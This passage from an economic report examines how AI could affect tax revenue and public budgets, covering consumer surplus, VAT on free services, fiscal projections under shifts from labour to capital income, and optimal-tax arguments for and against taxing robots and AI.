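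The initiative would have limited that risk by taxing people who lived in California on 1 January 2026. Moving after that date would not have avoided the tax, but anyone who anticipated the proposal in late 2025 could still have left in time. When people leave, the state also loses the income tax they would have paid later. That loss is large if they are about to sell their shares and small if they never will. Saez and Zucman, who support the tax, argue that even a permanent version would raise substantial revenue after allowing for departures. If California's billionaires pay 0.2 percent of their wealth in income tax each year, as estimated, the 5 percent tax equals 25 years of those payments and the 2 percent compromise equals ten.

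## Consumer surplus: AI value that no tax touches

Customers never owe tax on what they save from a price cut, whereas owners of AI shares may eventually sell them and pay tax on the gain. In the $100,000 example, the employer passed its whole saving on to customers, and the federal government collected nothing on it.

### What a price cut does to tax receipts

Suppose five people want a will, and they value one at $500, $400, $300, $200 and $100. A law firm charges $300 per will, including 20 percent VAT, and spends $150 per will on staff. An AI service then offers equally good wills for $60 each, including VAT, and spends $40 per will on computing.

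| | Law firm, $300 | AI service, $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 3 | 5 |
| Sales | $900 | $300 |
| VAT | $150 | $50 |
| Profit | $300 | $50 |
| Corporate tax at 25 percent | $75 | $12.50 |
| Consumer surplus | $300 | $1,200 |

Consumer surplus quadruples, while VAT and corporate tax together fall from $225 to $62.50. The government also loses the tax on the law firm's staff. Sales revenue falls because the price drops by 80 percent and only two more people buy. If 15 people had bought wills at $60, neither sales revenue nor VAT would have fallen.

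Of the extra $900 of surplus, $720 is money that the three original customers no longer spend on wills. They can spend it on something else, and a government can tax that purchase. The other $180 is the amount by which the two new customers value their wills above the price, and no money corresponds to that benefit.

Consumer surplus is neither income nor part of the price, so income tax and VAT both miss it. A customer who would have paid $500 gains $440 from buying at $60. A tax authority could tax that gain only if it knew the customer's maximum price, and the customer has no reason to reveal it.

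Many AI services are free, so there is no price for VAT to apply to. Italy's tax authority has tried to charge VAT on free social networks by arguing that users exchange their personal data for access, which makes registration a taxable barter, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Italy's Tax Authorities Target Free Online Services for VAT*. It has demanded €888 million from Meta, €140 million from LinkedIn and €13 million from X, according to VATCalc's *Italy Meta, X and LinkedIn VAT assessment*.

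The European Commission's working paper of November 2025 gives Italy little support. It doesn't back the general barter theory, and it rejects using the price of an ad-free subscription to value the data of people who don't pay, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Data as Consideration?*. VAT might still apply where a platform gives better service to users who share more data, according to Ashurst's *The EU VAT Committee's response to Italy on "Free" Tech services*. In November 2026 an advocate general, who advises the EU's top court but doesn't bind its judges, concluded in a case about Facebook that a network can't call itself free if it requires personal data, according to Baldari (2026), *Un Social network non può dirsi "gratuito"*.

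Even if Italy won, it would tax only what the data is worth to the company. If a chatbot is worth €1,000 a year to someone whose data is worth €50 to the company, a 20 percent VAT raises €10.

### Asking people what they would accept

Economists can estimate surplus by asking people how much money they would accept to go without a product. In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked American users whether they would accept a payment to give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month. Each person received one offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Subscribers who accepted would also save their subscription fee, so their answers measure what the service is worth to them beyond its price.

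The calculation for March 2026, with 1,908 respondents, had four steps:

1. The economists fitted a curve to the answers, showing the share of users who would refuse each amount.
2. They found the amount that half of users would accept. This median was $11.48 a month.
3. They calculated the average from the area under the curve, up to the $500 limit. Someone who would refuse anything below $80 adds $80 to that area. The average was $124.50.
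4. They multiplied the average by 115 million adult users and by 12 months, which gives $172 billion a year.

| Survey | Average value per user per month | Users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | 82 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | 115 million | $172 billion |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the newest estimate of consumer surplus, $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user fell slightly after March, so all the growth since then has come from new users. The 2024 estimate, from Collis, and the July 2025 estimate both use $98 per user, so the increase between them also comes entirely from the number of users.

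These totals depend heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. In March 2026, the 12 percent of respondents who refused even $500, the highest offer, accounted for about $60 of the $124.50 average. Using the median instead would give a total of about $16 billion, while raising the limit to $1,000 could add almost half to the estimate.

The answers were also hypothetical, since nobody had to give up ChatGPT. An earlier study of Facebook used offers that researchers might carry out and found a median value of $37.76 a month, according to Brynjolfsson (2025). That shows the method can work with real money, but it doesn't test the answers about AI.

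A bigger problem for tax purposes is that 49 percent of the March respondents used AI for work. A freelance translator who would lose clients without it might demand $500 to give it up for a month, but much of that $500 would replace income the government already taxes. Part of the $172 billion may therefore already be in the tax base.

The whole $172 billion equals about 3 percent of federal receipts, so the amount at stake is still modest. A rough calculation in HSBC's *The billions of AI consumer surplus* puts the surplus at perhaps $250 billion in 2027, or 0.8 percent of GDP.

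### How much the producers keep

Customers usually get most of the value of an innovation. William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2 percent of it between 1948 and 2001, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his work by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Their share was about 7 percent in the first year, then shrank by a fifth each year as rivals imitated them, falling below 1 percent after ten years. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the analysis to major industries and again found that producers kept a tiny fraction.

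The early figures for AI fit this pattern. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson, who compare the $97 billion of surplus in 2024 with about $7 billion of American revenue at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. The companies' own gain was smaller still, because their costs came out of that revenue.

But 2.2 percent is an average across very different industries. Nobody can charge much for knowledge in the public domain, such as weather forecasting, while drug companies with strong patents can keep a large part of the value they create. AI companies could keep a large or a small share. A company with the only model good enough for some valuable task could charge close to the most its customers would pay. Ordinary users, though, seem to find the main chatbots interchangeable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference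 in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

Nordhaus also counted only profits above the normal return. If an AI company keeps 2 percent of the value it creates in such profits, a government can still tax its engineers' pay and its suppliers' profits.

His estimate also points to a risk in taxing gains in share prices. Technology shares gained about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which would have made sense if the companies could keep 90 percent of the value they created. Nordhaus's figures justified a gain of only $400 billion. If investors in AI are making the same mistake, some of the capital gains that California taxes today reflect expected profits that will instead go to customers as lower prices.

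### When a household does the work itself

Suppose a household in a country with a 20 percent VAT pays an accountancy firm €600 a year to prepare its tax return. After VAT, the firm keeps €500, of which it spends €400 on staff and €50 on rent and software, leaving €50 in profit. The average OECD tax rate on the cost of employing someone is 34.9 percent, according to Windfall Trust. At that rate, and with a 25 percent corporate tax, the government collects €252, including VAT.

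The household then buys one month of a foreign company's AI model for €20 and does the tax return itself. All the tax connected with the accountant disappears, and the only new tax is €3.33 of VAT on the subscription. But the household has €580 left. Suppose it spends this on meals at a restaurant that divides its revenue between staff, other costs and profit in the same proportions as the accountancy firm.

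| Tax | Accountant | AI model and restaurant meals |
|---|---|---|
| VAT | €100 | €100 |
| Taxes on pay | €140 | €135 |
| Corporate tax | €12 | €12 |
| Total | €252 | €247 |

The government recovers almost all the tax if the restaurant can find staff, who might include the former accountant. If the household buys a €580 imported laptop instead, the government gets the full €100 of VAT but little tax on pay or profit. If the household spends the money on a holiday abroad, the government keeps only the €3.33. In the United States, some purchases could raise more for state governments than the accountant did, because most state sales taxes cover clothes but not accountants' fees.

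Taxes already encourage people to do such work themselves. If the household pays 40 percent tax on extra earnings, it has to earn €1,000 to pay the €600 bill, and the firm's staff take home about €260 of that. If the household does its own tax return, it spends time on it but owes no tax on that work. AI reduces the time and skill required, so more people will find it worthwhile to do the work themselves.

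*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence of what people do with the time AI saves them at home. The economists studied the web browsing of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Because households that use ChatGPT may differ from others, the economists looked at browsing in 2021, before its release. Households that had spent more time on sites whose functions ChatGPT could take over were more likely to adopt it later. Using that difference, the economists estimated that adopting ChatGPT greatly increased leisure browsing but did not change the time spent on productive online tasks, such as education and job search.

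They infer that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient. That range comes from a model of how people divide their time, since the data don't measure how much people got done. The data also leave out phones and everything people do offline. The estimated rise in leisure browsing, to more than four times its previous level, is so large that the exact numbers deserve caution. If leisure browsing did rise, though, much of the benefit is free time, which yields no tax unless people use it to earn or spend more.

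HSBC makes a similar distinction between uses of AI that save money and those that save only time. Money saved on tutors, travel agents and software could go to clothing, entertainment and eating out, but many uses of AI replace services that were already free, such as web search.

### Whether falling prices hurt the budget

Ieong and colleagues argue that when AI's gains reach consumers as lower prices or free services, they escape the tax system, while governments have to spend more on displaced workers. But the size of this consumer surplus is a poor guide to the revenue at risk, because the loss depends on what the AI replaces. If someone asks a chatbot for a recipe instead of searching the web, the government loses little or no revenue, however much the person enjoys the result. If someone buys a will from an AI service instead of a law firm, the government loses tax on the firm's staff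 and profits.

Governments also buy services that AI could make cheaper. Suppose a government spends €1,000 billion a year, including €200 billion on legal work, software, translation and administration. If AI halves the cost of that work, the government saves €100 billion, enough to cover a 10 percent fall in revenue. The net saving is smaller if the government cuts its own staff, because they pay tax. At the OECD average rate, about €21,000 of the €60,000 spent on an official comes back as tax.

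Cheaper goods may also reduce the support people need, but only slightly. Suppose someone living on benefits needs €1,500 a month and spends €100 of it on things AI could supply, such as tutoring or software. Even if those became free, the government could cut support by only about 7 percent. AI would do less to lower the cost of rent, which depends on land and planning rules, or care, which depends on people's time. If better-off households spend the money they save on housing in cities that build few homes, rents will rise, and so will the cost of housing support.

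Debts don't shrink when prices fall. US federal debt is about 101 percent of GDP. If prices across the economy fell by 10 percent while output stayed the same, GDP in dollars would fall by 10 percent and tax revenue by roughly as much. The debt would stay the same in dollars but rise to about 112 percent of GDP. Reuters' *What AI windfall?* (2026) reports that debt exceeds annual output in most rich economies. Social Security payments wouldn't fall with prices either, because American law raises them when consumer prices rise but doesn't cut them when prices fall.

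However, cheaper AI services need not lower prices across the whole economy. A central bank can cut interest rates until other prices rise enough to bring inflation back to its target. Incomes and tax revenue then keep growing in dollar terms. Price and Suresh describe a scenario in which AI is sold at cost and both prices and revenue fall. They suggest monetary or fiscal measures of this kind but warn against adding too much debt. Central banks can also run out of room to cut rates, as Japan's did around the turn of the century.

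If inflation stays steady and AI raises productivity, US debt will be smaller relative to GDP than it would otherwise be. Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth a year would leave it at about 136 percent of GDP in thirty years, instead of 175 percent. Only 2 points of that 39-point improvement come from higher revenue relative to GDP, while 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Social Security, for example, links a new retiree's pension to wages but afterwards raises it only with prices. When productivity growth raises wages, existing pensions don't rise with them, so pensions take up a smaller share of GDP.

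That saving may not last. Dynan and colleagues note that American governments have kept most other spending roughly stable relative to GDP for decades, so they may decide to share the gains. Some of AI's benefits to consumers would also cost governments money directly. If AI helps people live longer, for example, governments will pay their pensions for longer. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, lists longer lives as one of five effects that could together cancel more than half of the budget gain from an AI productivity boom.

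### Whether to tax the surplus at all

Governments have never tried to tax the surplus from antibiotics, tap water or web search, although it must be enormous. Taxing it would be hard even with perfect information, since a student who values a free chatbot at $500 a month may not have the money to pay a tax on that value.

A flat charge would be simple but crude. If the United States charged every AI user $10 a month, just over half would pay and the rest would stop using AI, taking the March 2026 answers at face value. The charge would raise about $7 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of federal receipts. Those who stopped would lose something they valued, and the Treasury would gain nothing from them. More users might stop than the answers suggest, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

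Such a tax also would not fall mainly on the rich. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the value people placed on AI was tied most strongly to how often they used it and only weakly to their income.

The argument for taxing AI is stronger when the AI replaces paid work, because ordinary taxes already push households towards doing that work themselves. Korinek and Lockwood suggest heavier taxes on goods that people use alongside untaxed activities, which here could mean the AI subscription. But the tax on the €20 subscription would have to be about 15 times its price before VAT to replace the €252 of tax on the accountant. The household that spent its savings at a restaurant had already replaced nearly all of that revenue.

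## What budget models project when income moves from labour to capital

Economists have built several models of what AI would do to public budgets, and most of them start from the same equation. Revenue is output multiplied by an average tax rate, and the average depends on how income divides between workers and owners:

revenue = output × (labour tax rate × labour share + capital tax rate × capital share)

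Suppose a country taxes labour income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent, and workers receive 60 percent of output. Tax on labour comes to 18 percent of output and tax on capital to 6 percent, so revenue is 24 percent. Each percentage point of output that moves from workers to owners costs the government 0.15 percent of output.

Growth has the opposite effect. If output rises from 100 to 110, the government can collect the same 24 with an average tax rate of 21.8 percent. The average rate falls to that level when the labour share falls to about 45 percent. This is the break-even share, at which revenue in money terms is the same as before. It equals (*r*/(1 + *g*) − *k*)/(*l* − *k*), where *r* is initial revenue as a share of output, *g* is the growth rate of output, and *l* and *k* are the tax rates on labour and capital.

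The result depends heavily on the capital rate. The table keeps the labour rate at 30 percent and growth at 10 percent.

| Tax rate on capital income | Revenue at the start, share of output | Break-even labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 20 percent | 53 percent |
| 15 percent | 24 percent | 45 percent |
| 25 percent | 28 percent | 9 percent |

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's low estimate of the tax rate on equipment and software puts the United States near the first row. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) still uses that estimate. Michel's higher estimates of the tax on investment put the country at or beyond the last row.

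### Revenue in dollars and revenue as a share of the economy

ITIF bases its claim that AI won't destroy the tax base on a break-even calculation. Its model starts with a labour share of 57 percent, a 17 percent tax rate on labour and total revenue of $4.7 trillion. With ordinary growth and no change in the labour share, revenue would be $4.9 trillion a year later. For revenue to fall below $4.7 trillion instead, the labour share would have to drop to about 52 percent within that year. To keep revenue below that level, the share would have to fall to 47 percent in the second year and about 21 percent in the tenth. ITIF contrasts this with an average decline of 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years.

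The model understates ITIF's case because it subtracts the tax lost on pay but adds no tax on the capital income that replaces it. If owners paid even half the labour rate on that income, revenue in the tenth year would exceed $4.7 trillion with a labour share of zero.

The calculation also uses nominal dollars, so inflation raises the revenue it counts. ITIF's results imply growth of about 4.5 percent a year, roughly half of which is inflation. With 2 percent growth after inflation, the same method gives a break-even share of about 39 percent in the tenth year instead of 21 percent.

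Most other economists measure revenue against output because the cost of government tends to rise with the economy. In the tenth year of ITIF's projection, revenue of $4.7 trillion would be about 11 percent of GDP, down from 17 percent. Prices would be about a quarter higher, so each dollar would buy about a fifth less. Nurses and soldiers would also expect pay closer to what a richer private sector offers.

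*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, describes a much faster change than ITIF thinks plausible. In its extreme scenario, the labour share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, and annual growth reaches 15 percent. If labour income were taxed at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent, revenue would fall from 24 to about 22 percent of output but still rise in money terms because of that growth. Nearly one in five workers in cognitive jobs would be unemployed, and the government would have to support many of them.

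### Results from six models

The models agree on whether AI raises or lowers the average tax rate, but their results range from a large gain to a severe loss. The newest model, in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026), covers the European Union and adds the cost of public services.

| Model | Government and period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF | United States, 10 years | Revenue in dollars falls only if the labour share drops to about 21 percent |
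| Iselin and Nunn | US federal, 2030 | Up to $216 billion more revenue |
| Dynan and colleagues | US federal, 30 years | Debt lower by 39 to 49 percent of GDP |
| Price and Suresh | US federal, 10 percent or all of human work displaced | Higher corporate tax receipts don't make up for lost tax on pay |
| Ieong and colleagues | Average OECD country, 10 years | Revenue between roughly flat and 15 percent lower |
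| Bastani and colleagues | 27 EU countries, after a burst of automation | Deficit nearly 1 percent of output higher, or 1.5 percent lower if public services don't grow |

Much of the disagreement between models comes from their assumptions about growth, the taxes owners pay, whether displaced workers find jobs, what AI companies charge and what governments spend.

### How much AI adds to growth

If AI raises productivity only slightly, it hardly affects the budget. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, combines a modest forecast from the University of Pennsylvania with the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb. It estimates that AI would make the American economy 1.9 percent larger by 2035 and cut federal debt by about $435 billion, which is about a fifth of the deficit that the budget office projects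 for 2030 alone.

Iselin and Nunn, at Yale University's Budget Lab, also project little change in federal revenue if AI adds only slowly to growth. Their $216 billion comes from a scenario of rapid growth, which Axios puts at 3.3 percent a year. The Congressional Budget Office expects about 1.8 percent, so by 2030 the economy in this scenario would be roughly 6 percent larger than in the office's forecast. Revenue would be only 3.3 percent larger, because part of the income would have moved from workers to owners. Iselin and Nunn estimate that the revenue gain would have been about twice as large if labour's and capital's shares of income had stayed at their 2026 levels.

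Revenue in the model also depends on how pay is divided among workers. It rises if AI raises high salaries more than low ones and falls if AI narrows the gap.

Faster growth usually pushes up interest rates, which makes government debt more expensive. Dynan and colleagues follow the Congressional Budget Office in assuming that rates rise by roughly as much as productivity growth does. If rates didn't move, an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth would reduce debt after thirty years by a further 12 percent of GDP. They say money from foreign investors might hold rates down, while heavy spending on computers and power plants might push them up.

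### Who earns the new income

Dynan and colleagues compare four scenarios with the official projection, in which federal debt reaches 175 percent of GDP in thirty years.

| Extra productivity growth per year | Jobs lost | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to current income | 136 percent |
| 0.5 points | None | The top fifth of households, from work and capital | 126 percent |
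| 0.5 points | 2 percent | The top fifth of households, from work and capital | 126 percent |
| 1 point | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 126 percent |

In the second row, greater inequality helps the budget because the top fifth of households pay a larger share of their income in federal tax than the average household does. In the last row, productivity gains are twice as large and GDP ends up 35 percent higher than it would have been, but debt is no lower than in the two rows above.

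The reason is the tax rate on the extra income. Dynan and colleagues work it out in four steps:

1. New investments that earn just the normal return pay about 10 percent, a rough average of the Congressional Budget Office's rates for equipment and buildings.
2. Economic rents and income from existing assets pay 28 percent, counting corporate and shareholder tax together.
3. If half of AI's income falls into each group, the average is 19 percent.
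4. An allowance for tax evasion brings this down to 15 percent.

If the same wealthy households earned the money partly from work, they would pay 25.9 percent in tax. Debt would then fall by 94 percent of GDP instead of 49 percent, to about 81 percent of GDP, which is below today's level.

Nobody knows whether the even split in step 3 is right. If AI's gains were all rent, owners would pay 28 percent before the allowance for evasion, about as much as highly paid workers. If competition held AI companies to the normal return, owners would pay 10 percent, and the fall in debt would be much smaller than 49 points.

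The last scenario applies the low rate only to the extra income from growth. But if 6 percent of workers lose their jobs and machines take over the work, some existing pay becomes capital income too. Dynan and colleagues ignore the lost tax because the displaced workers might be low earners who pay little. That omission would be serious if AI mainly replaced lawyers and software engineers.

### New jobs and the price of AI

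The RAND researchers expect AI to hit those workers hardest. Wenger (2026) summarises their work in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* and reports an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, especially in law, finance, analysis and software. The summary puts taxes on labour at about two thirds of federal revenue, a more careful figure than the original study's 84 percent.

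Price and Suresh's scenarios vary in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell close to cost. The equation shows why both matter. In the economy with output of 100, pay of 60 is taxed at 30 percent and capital income of 40 at 15 percent, which raises 24. AI then takes over jobs that account for a tenth of all pay, or 6, and costs almost nothing to run. The table shows the resulting revenue.

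| | Displaced workers find similar jobs | Displaced workers find no jobs |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies charge monopoly prices | 24.9 | 23.1 |
| AI companies sell at cost | 24.0 | 22.2 |

If displaced workers find new jobs and AI is sold at monopoly prices, the government taxes the same pay as before plus 6 of extra profit. If AI is sold at cost instead, customers spend what they save on whatever those workers now produce, and revenue stays the same.

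If the workers find no new jobs and AI companies charge as much as the old wages, 6 units of income move from pay to profit, and the tax on them halves. The government would have to double the tax rate on that profit to recover the lost revenue, which matches Price and Suresh's estimate. If AI is sold at cost, those 6 units disappear from national income in money terms, and there is no extra profit to tax.

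The changes are small because the jobs account for only a tenth of pay. If the people in them earned twice the average, revenue in the right-hand column would fall to 22.2 and 20.4, and further under a progressive income tax. Price and Suresh also consider an economy in which AI replaces all human work. If AI were sold at monopoly prices, revenue in the example would drop to 15. If it were sold at cost, most of the economy's money income would disappear, and taxes on labour or capital income would collect very little.

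The left-hand column is also too optimistic about the transition, because it compares the economy before anyone loses a job with the economy after everyone who lost one has found another. People who lose jobs can be out of work for months, so Price and Suresh expect a recession-sized shock even in this case.

### When the owners live abroad

Ieong and colleagues' projections are much more pessimistic than those of the American models. They simulate an average OECD country in six scenarios that vary the effects of AI. Over ten years, total revenue is roughly flat in the best scenario and 15 percent lower in the worst. For a country that collects the OECD average of 34 percent of GDP in tax, a 15 percent loss would be about 5 percent of GDP a year.

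Much of the difference comes from where the profits go. Suppose AI raises output from 100 to 110 and the labour share falls from 60 to 50 percent. Pay falls from 60 to 55, and capital income rises from 40 to 55. If pay is taxed at 30 percent and all the owners live in the country and pay 15 percent, revenue rises from 24 to 24.75. If the extra 15 of capital income goes to a foreign AI company that pays no tax there, revenue falls to 22.5. The American models can mostly leave out this problem because the United States hosts the leading AI developers.

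Bastani and colleagues find the same effect in Europe. In their main scenario, capital takes over a further 5 percent of tasks in private business and 2.5 percent in public services, and automating a task saves 20 percent of its cost. Output grows by 12 percent, but tax receipts grow more slowly because capital is taxed less than labour. Deficits rise more in countries with a wider gap between the two tax rates, and the increase in Slovakia and Greece is more than three times that in Luxembourg and the Netherlands. If foreigners own the new machines, governments lose further revenue, including VAT, because the owners spend their income abroad.

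They also assume that investors will supply as much capital as firms want at a fixed price. Wages then rise with automation, because more machines make the remaining human work more valuable. If the amount of capital is fixed, wages fall instead, although the deficit changes less.

### What governments spend

The result for Europe depends most on public services. Hospitals and schools spend much of their budgets on staff, so their costs rise when wages rise elsewhere. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, adds less than 0.1 percent of output to the deficit in this model. The main problem is that people want more health care and education as they get richer. If governments meet that demand, public services keep their share of the economy while the tax base shrinks, and the deficit grows by nearly 1 percent of output.

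If governments instead provide the same services as now, spending on them falls by about 2 percent of output. That more than covers the lost revenue, and the deficit shrinks by 1.5 percent. Governments could also expand public services by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, but demand would grow by 11.3 percent, so some patients and parents would probably pay for private care and schools.

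Slower growth in pensions and benefits could also close the gap. Bastani and colleagues assume that these payments grow as fast as the economy. If governments linked them to prices or wages, which grow more slowly in the model, the saving would exceed the increase in the deficit. Pensioners and people on benefits would then fall behind everyone else.

The American projections already include savings of this kind, which account for most of the fall in debt in Dynan and colleagues' first scenario. Spending that Congress sets each year, on areas such as defence, research and transport, is projected to fall from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056, which would break with decades of practice.

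Support for displaced workers would instead worsen the budget. Dynan and colleagues add no new programmes to their estimates, but paying $20,000 a year to six percent of the American labour force, about 10 million people, would cost $200 billion a year. Ieong and colleagues include support, under assumptions they describe as relatively modest, and it raises their worst-case loss from 15 percent of revenue to 28 percent.

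Other American estimates put the cost of displacement between these two. According to an analysis in the libertarian magazine Reason (2026), unemployment benefits, health cover, retraining and lower wages for young people would offset 15 to 40 percent of the new revenue from AI, and a universal payment could cost more than all of it. In an earlier Yale study that Gaudette and Moller describe, AI cuts the 2035 deficit by 1.6 percent of GDP if nobody stops working. Allowing for people leaving the workforce and some spending on displaced workers halves the improvement to 0.8 percent.

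## Taxing automation: what optimal-tax theory says about robots and AI

In most budget models, tax revenue falls when income moves from workers to owners, because governments tax owners' income more lightly. In 2017, Bill Gates proposed taxing robots to replace the taxes that displaced workers used to pay. Economists who have modelled the idea mostly recommend a small or temporary tax, for reasons that have little to do with revenue.

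### What the government can't see

Economists use optimal-tax models to work out which taxes would make a population best off. In these models, the government, called the planner, believes an extra $100 does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, so it wants to move income from people with high wages to people with low wages. But it can observe only people's total earnings, not their hourly wages or hours worked.

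Suppose a software engineer can earn $60 an hour and a machine operator $20. An operator who works 40 hours earns $800 a week, and the planner would like to add $400, funded by taxes on engineers. But the $400 has to go to everyone who earns $800, and an engineer can earn that in just over 13 hours. If the top-up is generous enough and taxes on high pay are heavy enough, engineers will choose the shorter week, and the tax revenue that funds the top-up will disappear.

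The planner can't offer low earners a deal that high earners would prefer to their own, a limit economists call the incentive constraint. The planner therefore has to weigh greater equality against the work people would stop doing.

### Why the theory starts with untaxed machines

A farmer can harvest a field with a machine that costs $10,000 or with workers who cost $12,000. A 25 percent tax on the machine raises its price to $12,500, so the farmer hires the workers. The harvest then uses $2,000 more of the economy's resources, and the government collects nothing. A tax on households' wheat purchases would have raised revenue, and the farmer would still have used the machine.

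The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees turned this intuition into a theorem in 1971. Their production-efficiency result says that a government should not tax the goods that firms use to make other goods, even if its remaining taxes discourage people from working or spending. Robots, chips and AI services for businesses are all goods of this kind. The result needs several assumptions:

- The government can tax every good and every kind of work at its own rate. It could charge engineers more than operators even when both earn $800.
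- Firms compete, and they either make no profit above the normal return or pay all of it in tax.
- Markets otherwise work well. People can borrow against their future pay, for example, and a firm's decisions don't harm others in ways that prices ignore.

No real income tax meets the first condition, because everyone with the same income faces the same schedule. This alone doesn't justify a robot tax. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that machines should still go untaxed if workers are perfect substitutes, for example if an hour of an engineer's work can always replace three of an operator's. A tax on machines then can't change the pay gap between them.

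In practice, operators and engineers do different work. Robots replace operators and make engineers more valuable, so a tax on robots might raise the operator's wage to $22 and lower the engineer's to $58. The operator would then earn $880 a week, and the engineer would need to work more than 15 hours to match it. That makes the short week less tempting to the engineer, so the planner can afford a bigger top-up.

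A tax on robots lowers output because firms use fewer of them. But the first robots firms give up are the ones barely worth buying, so a very low tax causes almost no economic loss and still affects wages. Some tax on robots is therefore better than none, as long as the planner wants to redistribute towards operators and robots haven't yet taken over all their work.

### A tax that ends when today's workers retire

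To work out how large the tax should be, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, modelled a labour market with routine and non-routine occupations. People choose one before they start work and can't change later. Robots replace routine workers, make non-routine workers more productive and get cheaper every year. The economists chose the speed of these changes to match American pay gaps and occupations from 1987 to 2017. These are the rates in the 2020 revision of the paper:

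| | 2018–2027 | 2028–2037 | 2038–2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot prices fall at the past pace** | | | |
| Best tax on robots | 5.1 percent | 2.2 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Non-routine wage as a multiple of routine wage | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| **Robot prices fall as fast as computer prices did** | | | |
| Best tax on robots | 5.7 percent | 0.2 percent | 0 |
| Non-routine wage as a multiple of routine wage | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.1 |

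The best robot tax fades over time and reaches zero once the older routine workers retire. These workers can no longer retrain, so protecting their wages doesn't affect anyone's choice of occupation. Young people still have that choice, and fewer would train for other work if the planner made routine work more rewarding.

In the lower half of the table, the tax nearly disappears as the wage gap widens. Robots have become so cheap that it is no longer efficient for routine workers to work many hours, so supporting their wages achieves little. Nearly all young people train for non-routine work.

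Compared with the best income tax and no robot tax, the robot tax brings the population as a whole a modest gain, worth 0.21 percent of consumption. Older routine workers gain up to 2.2 percent, and non-routine workers already in the labour force lose about as much. A summary by the same economists on the policy site VoxEU gives different rates of 7, 3 and 1 percent.

A planner starting in 1988 would have set the robot tax at 9.1 percent and ended it by 2018. But Rebelo and colleagues point out that later governments would be tempted to break this plan. A government that took over in 2018 would find a new group of routine workers too old to retrain and want to start taxing robots again. If young people expect that, they have less reason to train for non-routine jobs. Office workers who chose their professions before generative AI may be the next such group, although the model doesn't include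 machines that do non-routine work.

### Reading the tax from wages

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derive a formula for the optimal robot tax that requires only the effect of robots on wages, with no assumptions about which tasks robots take over. They consider a small increase in the number of robots, together with a change in income tax that leaves people at every level of the income distribution as well off as before, so the only remaining effect is on government revenue.

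If robots widen pay gaps, the incentive constraint gets tighter. The planner can then keep everyone as well off only with a tax schedule under which people work a little less, so income tax raises less. The best robot tax equals the revenue lost for each extra dollar of robots:

robot tax = income tax rate × (total pay ÷ spending on robots) × response of work to pay gaps × response of pay gaps to robots

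Costinot and Werning put total American pay at 245 times spending on robots. Their baseline assumes people work about a third of a percent less when pay gaps widen by 1 percent. The other two numbers in this example are round.

1. Firms spend $1 billion on robots and $245 billion on pay. They buy 1 percent more robots, for $10 million.
2. Pay gaps widen by 0.003 percent, so people work 0.001 percent less.
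3. Total pay falls by $2.45 million. At an income tax rate of 20 percent, the government loses $490,000.
4. This is 4.9 percent of the $10 million, so the best tax on robots is 4.9 percent.

The real calculation uses estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo of how industrial robots affected different parts of the American wage distribution between 1990 and 2007. The result is a tax of 4.28 percent, or between about 3.8 and 6.4 percent under other assumptions. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes 2022), MIT's account of the study, gives a lower range of 1 to 3.7 percent and quotes Werning's view that supporters of a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

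The formula could be applied to AI, but no one has comparable wage estimates for it, and the result could be very different. If firms spent a tenth as much on AI as on pay, the same 0.003 percent widening of pay gaps would justify a tax of only 0.2 percent. If AI narrowed pay gaps, the formula would imply a subsidy.

The robot tax also matters much less than the income tax. In a simulated economy, Costinot and Werning find that if the government also sets the best income tax, the best tax on machines is between zero and 5.4 percent, depending on how much the government cares about the poor. If it can't change a flat income tax of 27 percent, the best policy on machines ranges from an 11 percent subsidy to a 126 percent tax, because that policy is then the only way to redistribute income. Even then, the gains are far smaller than those from reforming the income tax.

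Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, finds that most of the gains come from adjusting the income tax, and that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds close to nothing. Whether robots should be taxed or subsidized is also uncertain. In this model, a subsidy is best while robots are expensive and a tax is best once they get cheaper, whereas the 2018 version of the paper found a small positive tax for the United States that became negligible as prices fell. The answer can change because routine workers are often in the middle of the wage distribution, so a robot tax that raises their pay brings them closer to the top but leaves low-paid manual workers further behind.

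### Workers who can't borrow

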